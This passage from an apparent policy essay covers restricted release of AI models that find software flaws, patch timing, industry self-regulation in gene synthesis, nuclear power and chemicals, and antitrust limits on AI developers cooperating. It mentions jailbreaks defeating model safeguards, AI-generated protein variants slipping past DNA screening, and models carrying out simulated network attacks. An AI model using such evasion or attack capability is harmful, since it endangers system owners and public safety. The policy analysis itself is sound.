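Patching early gives users more time to install the fix before attackers get stronger tools. In the invented timetable, the maintainer who responds quickly releases a patch on day 14, when attackers have only weaker tools, and most users install it long before the stronger ones arrive. The overloaded maintainer releases a patch 16 days before attackers get a model that can quickly turn it into an exploit. Anthropic's work on open-source software had too many cases like the overloaded maintainer's. In early September, just after the head start ended, Anthropic's dashboard showed only 421 patched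 flaws.

Leaving a flaw alone would avoid giving attackers the hint, but it is only safe if nobody else finds it.

### Will attackers find the same flaws?

Several people often find the same flaw at about the same time, as happened with Meltdown and the PHP problem. Maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, and Garrity expected more such cases because so many findings were waiting in Anthropic's queue. Some of those 18 patches may have been side effects of other work, but probably not all.

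Critics take frequent rediscovery as a sign that a restricted model adds little. It also makes the head start more valuable if defenders repair flaws quickly. Suppose, in another invented example, that a program has 1,000 flaws, defenders fix 100 of them, and attackers later search the original version and find 50. If both sides search at random, about five of the attackers' 50 will be among the repaired flaws, and 45 will still work. If AI models tend to notice the same flaws, the overlap might be 40, which leaves the attackers with ten. Frequent rediscovery therefore increases the benefit of fixing flaws, but it also makes attackers more likely to find those still waiting for repair.

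Models weaker than Anthropic's Mythos Preview find many of the same flaws. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company Aisle, gave other models the relevant pieces of the code that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. All eight that he tested caught a memory flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. But he had already done part of the work by choosing which code to show them, and a flaw is much easier to find in a short excerpt than in a whole codebase.

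Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence, because anyone could use it and it had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software before Anthropic announced Mythos. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported in July that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs.

Anthropic's reply, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), is that it was most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Epoch AI's evidence supports this. Epoch AI found a clear leap in the model's ability to write exploits, but was unsure how much better it was at finding flaws on the same budget. Exploits also help defenders weed out false alarms.

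If this is right, non-members lost less by being excluded than the lobbying for Glasswing places suggests. They could have used Opus 4.6 to look for flaws all spring, though with more false alarms. By the same reasoning, members' special access contributed little to some of their findings.

The day attackers matched Mythos may also be the wrong date for the start of the danger. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds most attackers back, and that they gain more from a private, unguarded model that helps with every stage of an attack. Such a model could help criminals use stolen passwords or spread through a network, and better patches would do little to stop either.

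### People who install fixes late

The hospital with the scan system is worse off than most users of shared software. A specialist quoted by SecureWorld expects cheap open-weight models to do the most harm to industrial equipment, security cameras, door controls and heating systems, whose owners often don't know what they have and seldom patch it. Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers, so an owner who never installs it is left more exposed, at least until attackers would have found the flaw themselves.

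Cheaper attacks make this more serious, because attackers may well target small towns that were never worth an expert's time. A full-length attempt at the simulated company network cost AISI about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models it matched most closely. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through, and Kimi K3 got further a month later.

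Companies can sometimes protect people who are slow to install fixes. Browser makers update their software automatically, and web hosts can block known attacks on customers' sites, as Cloudflare prepared to do for PHP. A head start probably helps outsiders most in these cases. It does little for a hospital that has to schedule every update itself, unless the maker of its scan system also pays for someone to install the fix.

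### Releasing the model to everyone, or to nobody

A developer could instead release the model to everyone at once, but block requests that look like attacks and close the accounts of people who keep making them. The two volunteers, the hospital's supplier and thousands of security firms could then all start on day 0, and nobody would have to lobby for a place. According to Epoch AI, sceptics of the alarm over Mythos point out that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe.

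Releasing a model to everyone with safeguards is attractive if the safeguards work. If they are too weak, one good jailbreak gives attackers the capability on the day of release, and defenders get no head start. If they are too strict, the model refuses much of ordinary defenders' work. Anthropic had no adequate safeguards in April but released Fable 5 two months later, which suggests that the choice was between general release in April and in June. Withholding a well-guarded version from everyone else for longer would have been hard to justify.

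Withholding the model from everyone has some advantages over giving it to selected defenders. Attackers would have no members' logins to steal, and 200 organisations wouldn't be holding lists of unpatched flaws. Competitors couldn't train on the model's answers. The developer could still scan important software itself and send the results to the maintainers.

But withholding a model only works if nobody else builds one like it. OpenAI was close behind from the start, and Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training the base model it had used for GLM-5.2. Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3* says the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". If the first model had been withheld, attackers would probably have caught up at about the same time, with fewer vulnerabilities fixed. Companies are also unlikely to give an AI developer all their private code to scan, and the long queue of open-source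 findings suggests that Anthropic couldn't have handled much more.

Restricting the strongest version for a few months while everyone else gets a guarded one therefore looks better than either alternative, provided the restriction lasts long enough for users to install the fixes. Z.ai also gave selected security partners early access, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), but planned to open GLM-5.3 to everyone after two weeks. In the invented timetable, a flaw found on the first day would just be patched by then, but most users would not have installed the patch until 106 days later.

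## What happened when the gene-synthesis, nuclear and chemical industries policed themselves?

A head start for defenders depends on AI developers and their customers following rules that the developers mostly wrote. Companies in three older industries also wrote their own safety rules, but each industry enforced them differently. Companies that make DNA to order test each newcomer and then largely trust it. American nuclear plants accept regular inspections by an industry institute, and a public regulator can close them. For most of the 1990s, American chemical companies assessed their own compliance.

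### Gene synthesis: one test at the door

A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes and ships the DNA. Some sequences belong to dangerous viruses or toxins. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in November 2009. The trade magazine GEN reported that they made 80% of all synthesised genes. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes the screening protocol they agreed to share. A member's software compares each order with a database of regulated pathogens and with public collections of sequences. If it finds a possible pathogen or toxin, a human expert accepts the order, rejects it or asks for more checks on the customer. Members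 also check who is ordering and keep records. AI developers combine the same two kinds of check by filtering requests and verifying users.

The consortium now has 36 companies, which together have about 80% of the world market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Companies that earn more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis can vote, while smaller ones and nonprofits can join but not vote. An applicant has to show that it can screen orders, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that no retest is required.

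A market share of 80% mainly reflects where ordinary customers shop, and someone with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. But screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver faster than its competitors.

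Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation placed orders that providers should have caught. Of the 38 providers tested, 36 shipped the material, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members and 24 of the 25 others, so membership made almost no difference. The testers had designed the orders to get past the checks, so members might still stop a less careful customer. Even so, an entry test that a company passed years ago is weak evidence that its screening works today.

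### A confidential repair

Screening software relies heavily on similarity to known threats, which became a problem once AI tools could redesign proteins. For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins. They ran these through four commercial screening systems, as heise online's *Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised* explains, and thousands went undetected.

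Before publishing, the team told the software's makers about the problem in confidence and worked with them on a fix. The updated systems were much better at flagging the redesigned proteins. The team also put the sensitive data under managed access, so researchers need approval to see it.

This was coordinated disclosure applied to biology, and it went more smoothly than the PHP case because the group had only a few screening systems to update. The repair was still incomplete. Zakaria and colleagues report that performance varied between tools in later tests of the updated software. The repair also did nothing about providers that don't screen at all.

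The gene-synthesis industry was therefore good at fixing a problem that every participant wanted fixed, but much worse at ensuring that each company screened properly. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* pointed out in December 2025 that there was not even an agreed way to verify that a provider's screening worked.

Under a policy the US government issued on 5 November 2026, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. NIST will verify the screening software and run mock attacks on both the software and the suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. It doesn't cover privately funded customers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Major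 American synthesis companies have endorsed a law that would cover the whole US market. Such a law would help them commercially, because competitors that now avoid the cost of screening would have to pay it too.

### Nuclear power: inspectors and embarrassment

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That December the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The head of one utility explained why: "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Another serious accident anywhere might have led the government to close every nuclear plant, because the country had other ways to make electricity.

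INPO's inspectors examine a plant's equipment and procedures, what its staff know and how well its managers run it. The institute then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gives the best-known account of how these ratings work. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a chief executive who described to Rees the annual meeting at which INPO's president showed all the chief executives each company's rating, by name. Those with the best ratings got praise and a plaque. Those with fours and fives had to sit through a frank discussion of their problems in front of their peers. The executive called this "management by embarrassment".

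INPO originally sent its written reports to the whole industry, but Rees noticed how tactful they were. Chief executives worried that the reports might hurt their companies, and the inspectors softened their criticism. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says this made discussions more candid. Executives still learned how their competitors rated, but no longer received the details.

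This arrangement might suit the Frontier Model Forum, whose members worry that honest reports will be used against them. The six chief executives could see one another's ratings without seeing any jailbreaks. But INPO backed its reports with inspections, so a company couldn't earn a good rating by not reporting problems.

A poor rating also costs money. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that the industry's collective insurance company considers the ratings when it sets a reactor's insurance costs. This gives owners a reason to improve even if a poor rating doesn't embarrass them.

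### The trouble at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows both how much INPO could do and how long it took to do it. A December 1984 evaluation found "clear evidence of declining performance" and described the problems as longstanding, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom chronology*.

In Rees's account, as Taylor and Wolak retell it, INPO found that the plant's managers were unwilling to enforce proper standards and that the parent company, Philadelphia Electric, gave too little support for change. A second evaluation a year later again found serious problems. INPO's president wrote the chief executive a stern letter and met privately with the company's leaders, but the next evaluation was still bad.

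INPO finally formed an industry panel, which harshly criticised the company's senior management. The board then pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted, and the plant became safer and more reliable.

Observers often cite this as the first proof that INPO could make a company obey. But the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was also pressuring the plant. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018) recounts how the NRC took action in 1987 over workers who slept on duty. The board therefore had more to worry about than the opinion of other utilities. And if INPO knew of a serious decline in 1984, embarrassment alone had not fixed it by 1987.

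### How much credit belongs to the regulator?

INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but in its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or delay starting them, until they had dealt with particular safety problems. A company that refused would have had to consider how the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", might respond. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

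American nuclear plants improved a great deal. Taylor and Wolak report that the plants produced less than 50% of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns also became less likely after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also changed its oversight after the accident, larger companies bought many of the plants and ran them more uniformly, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping their reactors running. INPO inspected every American plant, so there are no uninspected ones for comparison. High output is also an imperfect measure of safety, because an owner can raise it for a while by postponing a needed shutdown.

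Something like this seems to have happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 NRC inspectors were worried enough about corrosion to draft an emergency order closing it. Senior officials held off, partly to spare the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. In February 2002 workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel. INPO's inspections had not prevented this either. Some commentators think the NRC relies too much on INPO, and if they are right, having two inspectors provides less protection than it appears to.

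INPO probably deserves much of the credit for spreading good practice, and the NRC for making INPO's advice hard to refuse. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US commission examined INPO to see whether oil companies could copy it. The commission thought a government body could never match the industry's operational knowledge, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. But its co-chair, William Reilly, called INPO's work a complement to government, not a substitute for it.

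Nuclear utilities also had an unusual advantage because public agencies regulated their prices. This reduced competition between them and limited how much they could gain by taking risks. An engineer could show a colleague from another utility how to prevent a fault without losing customers to that utility.

### Chemicals: companies that marked their own work

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

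The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 recommended practices between them. The codes called for companies to reduce waste, for instance, but didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study in 2000.

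King and Lenox tested whether this worked by comparing members with non-members. They used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, in which factories report their emissions, to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme grew from 130 to 160 companies between 1990 and 1996.

Adding up pounds of pollution would have been misleading, because some chemicals are far more toxic than others. King and Lenox instead calculated a facility's emissions as

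E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₂₄₆e₂₄₆

Here e₁ is the number of pounds of the first chemical that the facility released, and w₁ is that chemical's toxicity weight. The weight is one divided by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that a company must report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

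King and Lenox then estimated how much a facility of the same size and type would normally emit in that year. If the normal figure is 50 and a facility emits 70, its score is 20. If its score falls to 10 the next year, it has improved relative to its sector. They combined these scores for all of a company's facilities, giving larger ones more weight.

The companies that joined tended to be large and well known. They also polluted more than similar companies outside the programme. That could be a good sign, because the worst polluters have the most to learn, but a company might also join to look respectable and then do little, especially if nobody checks.

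In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that allowed for lasting differences between companies, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

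The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Only the comparison with non-members shows that it would be wrong to credit the trade association's programme for this. Glasswing's totals have no comparison group, so the same caution applies to them. Responsible Care might have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the companies outside it, since non-members began to improve faster after 1990, but other changes in those years could also explain that.

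The study has important limits. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. The study also measured routine pollution, while the programme was a response to a catastrophic accident. Such accidents are too rare to compare in this way, so members might have become better at preventing another accident like Bhopal without it showing in the data.

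The association later brought in outside verifiers. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

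Outside verification makes it harder for a company to join for show, but an audit that finds good procedures doesn't establish that the company pollutes less. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether the later reforms reduced emissions.

### What separates the three cases

| | Gene synthesis | Nuclear power | Chemicals in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm to others if one company fails** | Probably serious | Could close the whole industry | Damage to reputation |
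| **Inspection** | Test on joining | About every two years | Self-assessment |
| **Penalty for poor work** | No binding one | Embarrassment, higher insurance costs, pressure to shut down | Expulsion, never used |
| **Regulator behind the rules** | Mostly voluntary guidance until 2026 | NRC can close a plant | None enforcing the codes |
| **Companies outside the group** | Hundreds | No operating plants | Most companies, mainly smaller ones |
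| **Result** | Almost all tested members failed | Large improvement with several causes | No faster improvement than outsiders |

Three cases can't show which condition matters most, because nuclear power had all of them at once. Shared danger is clearly not enough, though. Chemical companies knew that Bhopal had hurt them all, but that gave them a reason to improve the industry's image, which a company can do without reducing its emissions. King's list of what effective programmes have in common includes impartial evaluation and an outside threat, from either campaigners or the government.

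### Do the AI programmes meet these conditions?

An AI developer supervises its trusted-access customers more closely than the IGSC supervises its members, and it can act on what it sees without asking a committee of the customer's competitors. Trusted-access programmes are therefore closer to INPO than to Responsible Care on inspection and penalties.

But the developer mostly sees what happens inside its own systems. An INPO-style inspector would also visit contractors, such as the one through which outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview.

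The developers supervise one another much less. The Frontier Model Forum has announced no inspections or penalties for its information exchange, so it looks more like Responsible Care in the 1990s. The standards organisation that three of its members are planning could be stronger if it can fine and expel companies. It would also need its own inspectors, because those penalties would be of little use if it saw only what its members chose to send.

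AI developers share some risk, because politicians might restrict all similar models if criminals used one company's model to shut down hospitals. But a setback for one AI company can also bring customers to another. When US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 in June, its competitors could keep selling their models. An accident at one nuclear plant, by contrast, offered the other utilities almost no benefit. AI developers therefore have less reason than nuclear utilities to help a struggling competitor, and more reason to hide their own problems from competitors.

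A government that can force a company to withdraw a model poses a credible threat, but it does not yet have much ability to inspect developers. AISI and CAISI test what models can do, which is different from checking every two years how a developer vets its customers and contractors. The NRC could support INPO because its own staff knew the plants.

The AI programmes are weakest on coverage. No American nuclear plant could stay outside the system, while Z.ai released GLM-5.3 for anyone to download without permission from any American consortium. Good self-policing can keep a member's login from being the easiest route to a dangerous capability, but it can't control a model published by a non-member.

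Developers could start with the kind of test that embarrassed the DNA suppliers. An independent group could invent a security firm, apply to each trusted-access programme with convincing false papers and see how far it gets. The developers could keep the methods secret and publish only how many false applicants they admitted. They could repeat the test every year so that no programme could rely for long on a single pass.

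## Does antitrust law allow rivals to cooperate in this way?

An industry that polices itself has to agree on rules, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. In the United States, rivals can generally warn each other about attacks, but they take a much greater legal risk if they agree to delay a product. Whether they can lawfully shut a competitor out of something it needs depends mainly on who makes the decision and how much the competitor loses.

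### Illegal in itself, or judged by its effects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement as unreasonable in every case, or illegal "per se". For example, competitors who fix prices or divide up customers break the law even if their prices are fair.

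Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The challenger first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Safety alone is not a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had stopped engineers from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public, because Congress had already decided that it was good. AI developers can argue that an agreement leads to better products, but not that competing less would make people safer.

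Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If an illegal agreement made ten million subscriptions worth $20 less each, the companies would owe $600 million.

### Exchanging warnings

Competitors can break the law by exchanging information, even if they never agree on a price, as Madhavi Singh points out in an article on the antitrust risks of Glasswing. But the kind of information matters. If six AI developers told each other next year's prices, each could raise its own with less fear that a rival would undercut it. Sharing the address of a malicious website wouldn't help them raise prices.

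In 2000, the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, wanted electricity companies to exchange security practices and information about vulnerabilities. The US Justice Department said that October that it did not intend to challenge the plan, provided that members kept to physical and computer security and did not discuss prices, purchasing or future products. It said so in a business review letter, the document in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a company's planned conduct.

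In April 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, extended the reassurance to everyone. In a joint statement, they described threat information as typically very technical and quite unlike prices or business plans, and said they did not believe antitrust law was, or should be, a roadblock to sharing it.

In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew a broader document, their 2000 guidelines on how they judged collaboration of all kinds between competitors. The guidelines had generally promised not to challenge groups with at most 20% of a market. The agencies considered them out of date and referred companies to the statutes and court decisions. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The withdrawal didn't cover the 2014 statement, but that statement had relied on the guidelines for its general explanation.

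In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, wants them to presume that genuine AI research ventures help competition if they stick to work such as research and testing. A law that Congress expanded in 1993 already gives research ventures some protection. Courts must judge them by their effects, and ventures that notify the government in time can be liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages.

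Among the Frontier Model Forum's exchanges, jailbreak reports fit the conditions in the 2000 letter better than warnings about what an unreleased model can do. Both are security information, but the warnings also concern future products, which the electricity companies had agreed not to discuss. A developer could probably still share such a warning lawfully by describing the danger and leaving out the model's price, release date and training methods.

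### The 2015 act

Congress offered firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share threat information with the government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* explains that companies may also share it with each other. The act covers "cyber threat indicators", which include attack methods and vulnerabilities, and "defensive measures" against them. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

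The act's antitrust exemption allows private companies to exchange these items and help each other prevent, investigate or limit an attack. A separate provision protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows the act's rules. The law firm article on Mondaq also lists limits on public-records requests and on regulators' use of the information. The act does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or plans for future competition.

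The act covers many of the things a model finds, but it fits the model's own abilities poorly:

- **A flaw in the file-unpacking library** is a vulnerability, so two members of Glasswing could tell each other about it under the act.
- **A jailbreak** is less certain. The act covers ways of defeating controls that protect computer systems and the data in them. A jailbreak that exposes other customers' data probably qualifies. One that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen probably doesn't, because nobody is attacking a computer.
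- **A test result** showing that an unreleased model can write exploits doesn't identify a particular threat or vulnerability, so it is probably outside the act.
- **Access to the model** might count as help against attacks, which would bring it within the antitrust exemption. But the protection from lawsuits covers monitoring and sharing information, not supplying a tool.

The law has also become unreliable. It expired on 30 September 2025. On 12 November Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse. The law did lapse again, but only for a few days. A spending law signed on 3 February renewed it until 30 September 2026 and, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, applied retroactively from the original expiry date. Companies that had kept sharing information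 during the lapses were therefore protected, though they couldn't have counted on it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December.

At the start of November, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal of the information-sharing law in the annual defence bill. The House version of the bill included one, but the Senate version did not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists on a free-speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He accuses CISA, the cybersecurity agency, of threatening free speech in its past work. The Trump administration wants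 a renewal without such conditions.

A lapse probably matters less for antitrust than for other lawsuits. Exchanging malicious domains was lawful before 2015, and the 2014 statement did not depend on the act. But a company's lawyers may tell its security staff to wait while they check, and the warning may be out of date by the time they finish.

### Agreeing to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together for the sake of safety. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Four subscribers filed a lawsuit six days later. According to the suit, described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded in agreement on the day the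 essay was published.

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Instead, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. They also use his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

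The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and after the engineers' case they may not need to. Proving an agreement is harder, because several executives can say that slower progress would be wise without promising each other anything. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Talks about safety tests would be weak evidence of an illegal agreement, but a shared release timetable would be much stronger.

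In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, an uncomfortable precedent for AI developers that agree to delay a release. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to make such agreements. AI developers would be holding back something they consider dangerous rather than a safety improvement, but both kinds of agreement deny customers a better product. A court might condemn an agreement to delay without much further inquiry, especially if the developers set release dates together.

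A developer can delay its own model without its rivals' agreement, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI did with Astra. Antitrust law also lets companies lobby for legislation that would slow everyone down, even if they would profit from it.

US officials have been critical of an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports Ferguson's personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and permission to cooperate. He worries that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones stop competing. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which would go well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver. Critics outside the government agree with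 the officials, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

### A security firm without its rivals' model

Suppose a small firm tests banks' defences for a living. Anthropic rejects its application for access to Mythos, and a larger competitor that has access wins its customers. Two Supreme Court cases help show whether the small firm could sue.

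The Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers, whose members could not sell its news to outsiders. A newspaper could join fairly easily unless it competed with a member. If that member objected, the applicant had to win a vote of the membership and pay a large fee. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down these rules, even though other news agencies existed. The cooperative could still choose its members, but it could not consider whether an applicant would compete with one of them.

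The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops had formed a cooperative to buy goods cheaply, and it expelled one without a hearing. The Court held that the expulsion was not illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. Cooperatives need rules to function, and the lack of a hearing did not by itself break antitrust law. So the lack of an appeal procedure in Anthropic's programme, though it may be unfair, is not in itself an antitrust violation.

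In both cases competitors decided together, whereas a company that decides alone may generally choose its customers. The small firm would probably have to rely on section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolising a market, and show that Anthropic had a monopoly or was close to gaining one. That would be difficult now that the firm can apply to OpenAI or download GLM-5.3.

Singh thinks Glasswing is clearly a joint action because its members share technical data and best practices. She argues that denying outsiders the model could count as a collective refusal to deal, perhaps even one that is illegal per se, regardless of its effects. That seems too strong. Anthropic's contracts with the members are agreements, but courts normally judge agreements between a supplier and its customers by their effects. Anthropic also appears to have picked the members itself. A small firm left out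 of Glasswing would have a much better case if CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had jointly asked Anthropic to exclude it.

Singh also worried that Google could secure its browser while rivals waited, but Mozilla, which makes a competing browser, also had Mythos Preview. Her example of small security firms is more persuasive, because CrowdStrike had access from the first day and most small firms did not. A few months' advantage could win contracts that last for years, even if competing models soon appear.

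Axios suggested watching whether firms with access start building products that others can't match. If they do, a developer's choice of customers will shape the security market even without a monopoly. Anthropic has an additional conflict of interest because it sells a scanning product, Claude Security. Its rejection of a firm that competes with that product would deserve more suspicion than its rejection of one that failed an identity check. Publishing the reasons for rejections, without naming the firms, would help outsiders tell these cases apart.

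The two Supreme Court cases apply more directly to groups that rivals run together. If the Frontier Model Forum rejected Elon Musk's AI company because it competes with the members, the decision would resemble the Associated Press's rules. Rejecting it for failing to keep other companies' jailbreaks secure would be easier to defend. The Cyber Threat Alliance can cite the stationers' case if it expels a security company that contributes nothing, because its exchange would not work unless members had to contribute. The standards organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would need particular care, because if customers came to require its approval, refusing to certify a smaller developer could keep that developer out of the market.

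### European law

The European Union divides agreements in a similar way. Article 101 of its main treaty prohibits agreements whose "object" or effect is to restrict competition. If the object is harmful, as in price-fixing, the agreement is unlawful without proof of its effects. Companies can still defend an agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

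The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for threat information. Its cybersecurity directive of 2022 encourages companies to exchange such information, but the ordinary competition rules still apply. Technical warnings that contain no prices or product plans should rarely cause problems under those rules.

If AI companies agreed to slow down, they might break antitrust law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission treated the agreement as a restriction by object, although the companies had not fixed any prices.

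A rejected security firm might do somewhat better in Europe than in the United States, though it would still have to show that the developer dominated a market. In the *Bronner* case of 1998, the EU's Court of Justice required an excluded company to prove that the service it wanted was indispensable. The court relaxed this requirement in February 2025, in a case where Google had kept a car-charging app off Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Because Google had built the platform for other companies to use as well, the app's owner didn't have to prove that access was indispensable. But the court accepted that a dominant company may refuse access that would endanger a platform's security. An AI developer would use that defence, and it would be more convincing if the developer applied the same security rules to every applicant.

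### Does antitrust really stand in the way?

Amodei's request for a waiver implies that the law prevents useful conversations. The Frontier Model Forum makes the milder complaint that uncertainty about what companies may share can undermine the exchange of information. Its members' agreement took a year of legal work, which is a long time when a restricted model's head start may last only months.

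But the members did sign it and have been sharing under it without an exemption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company didn't need to wait for one before starting safety work with its rivals. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

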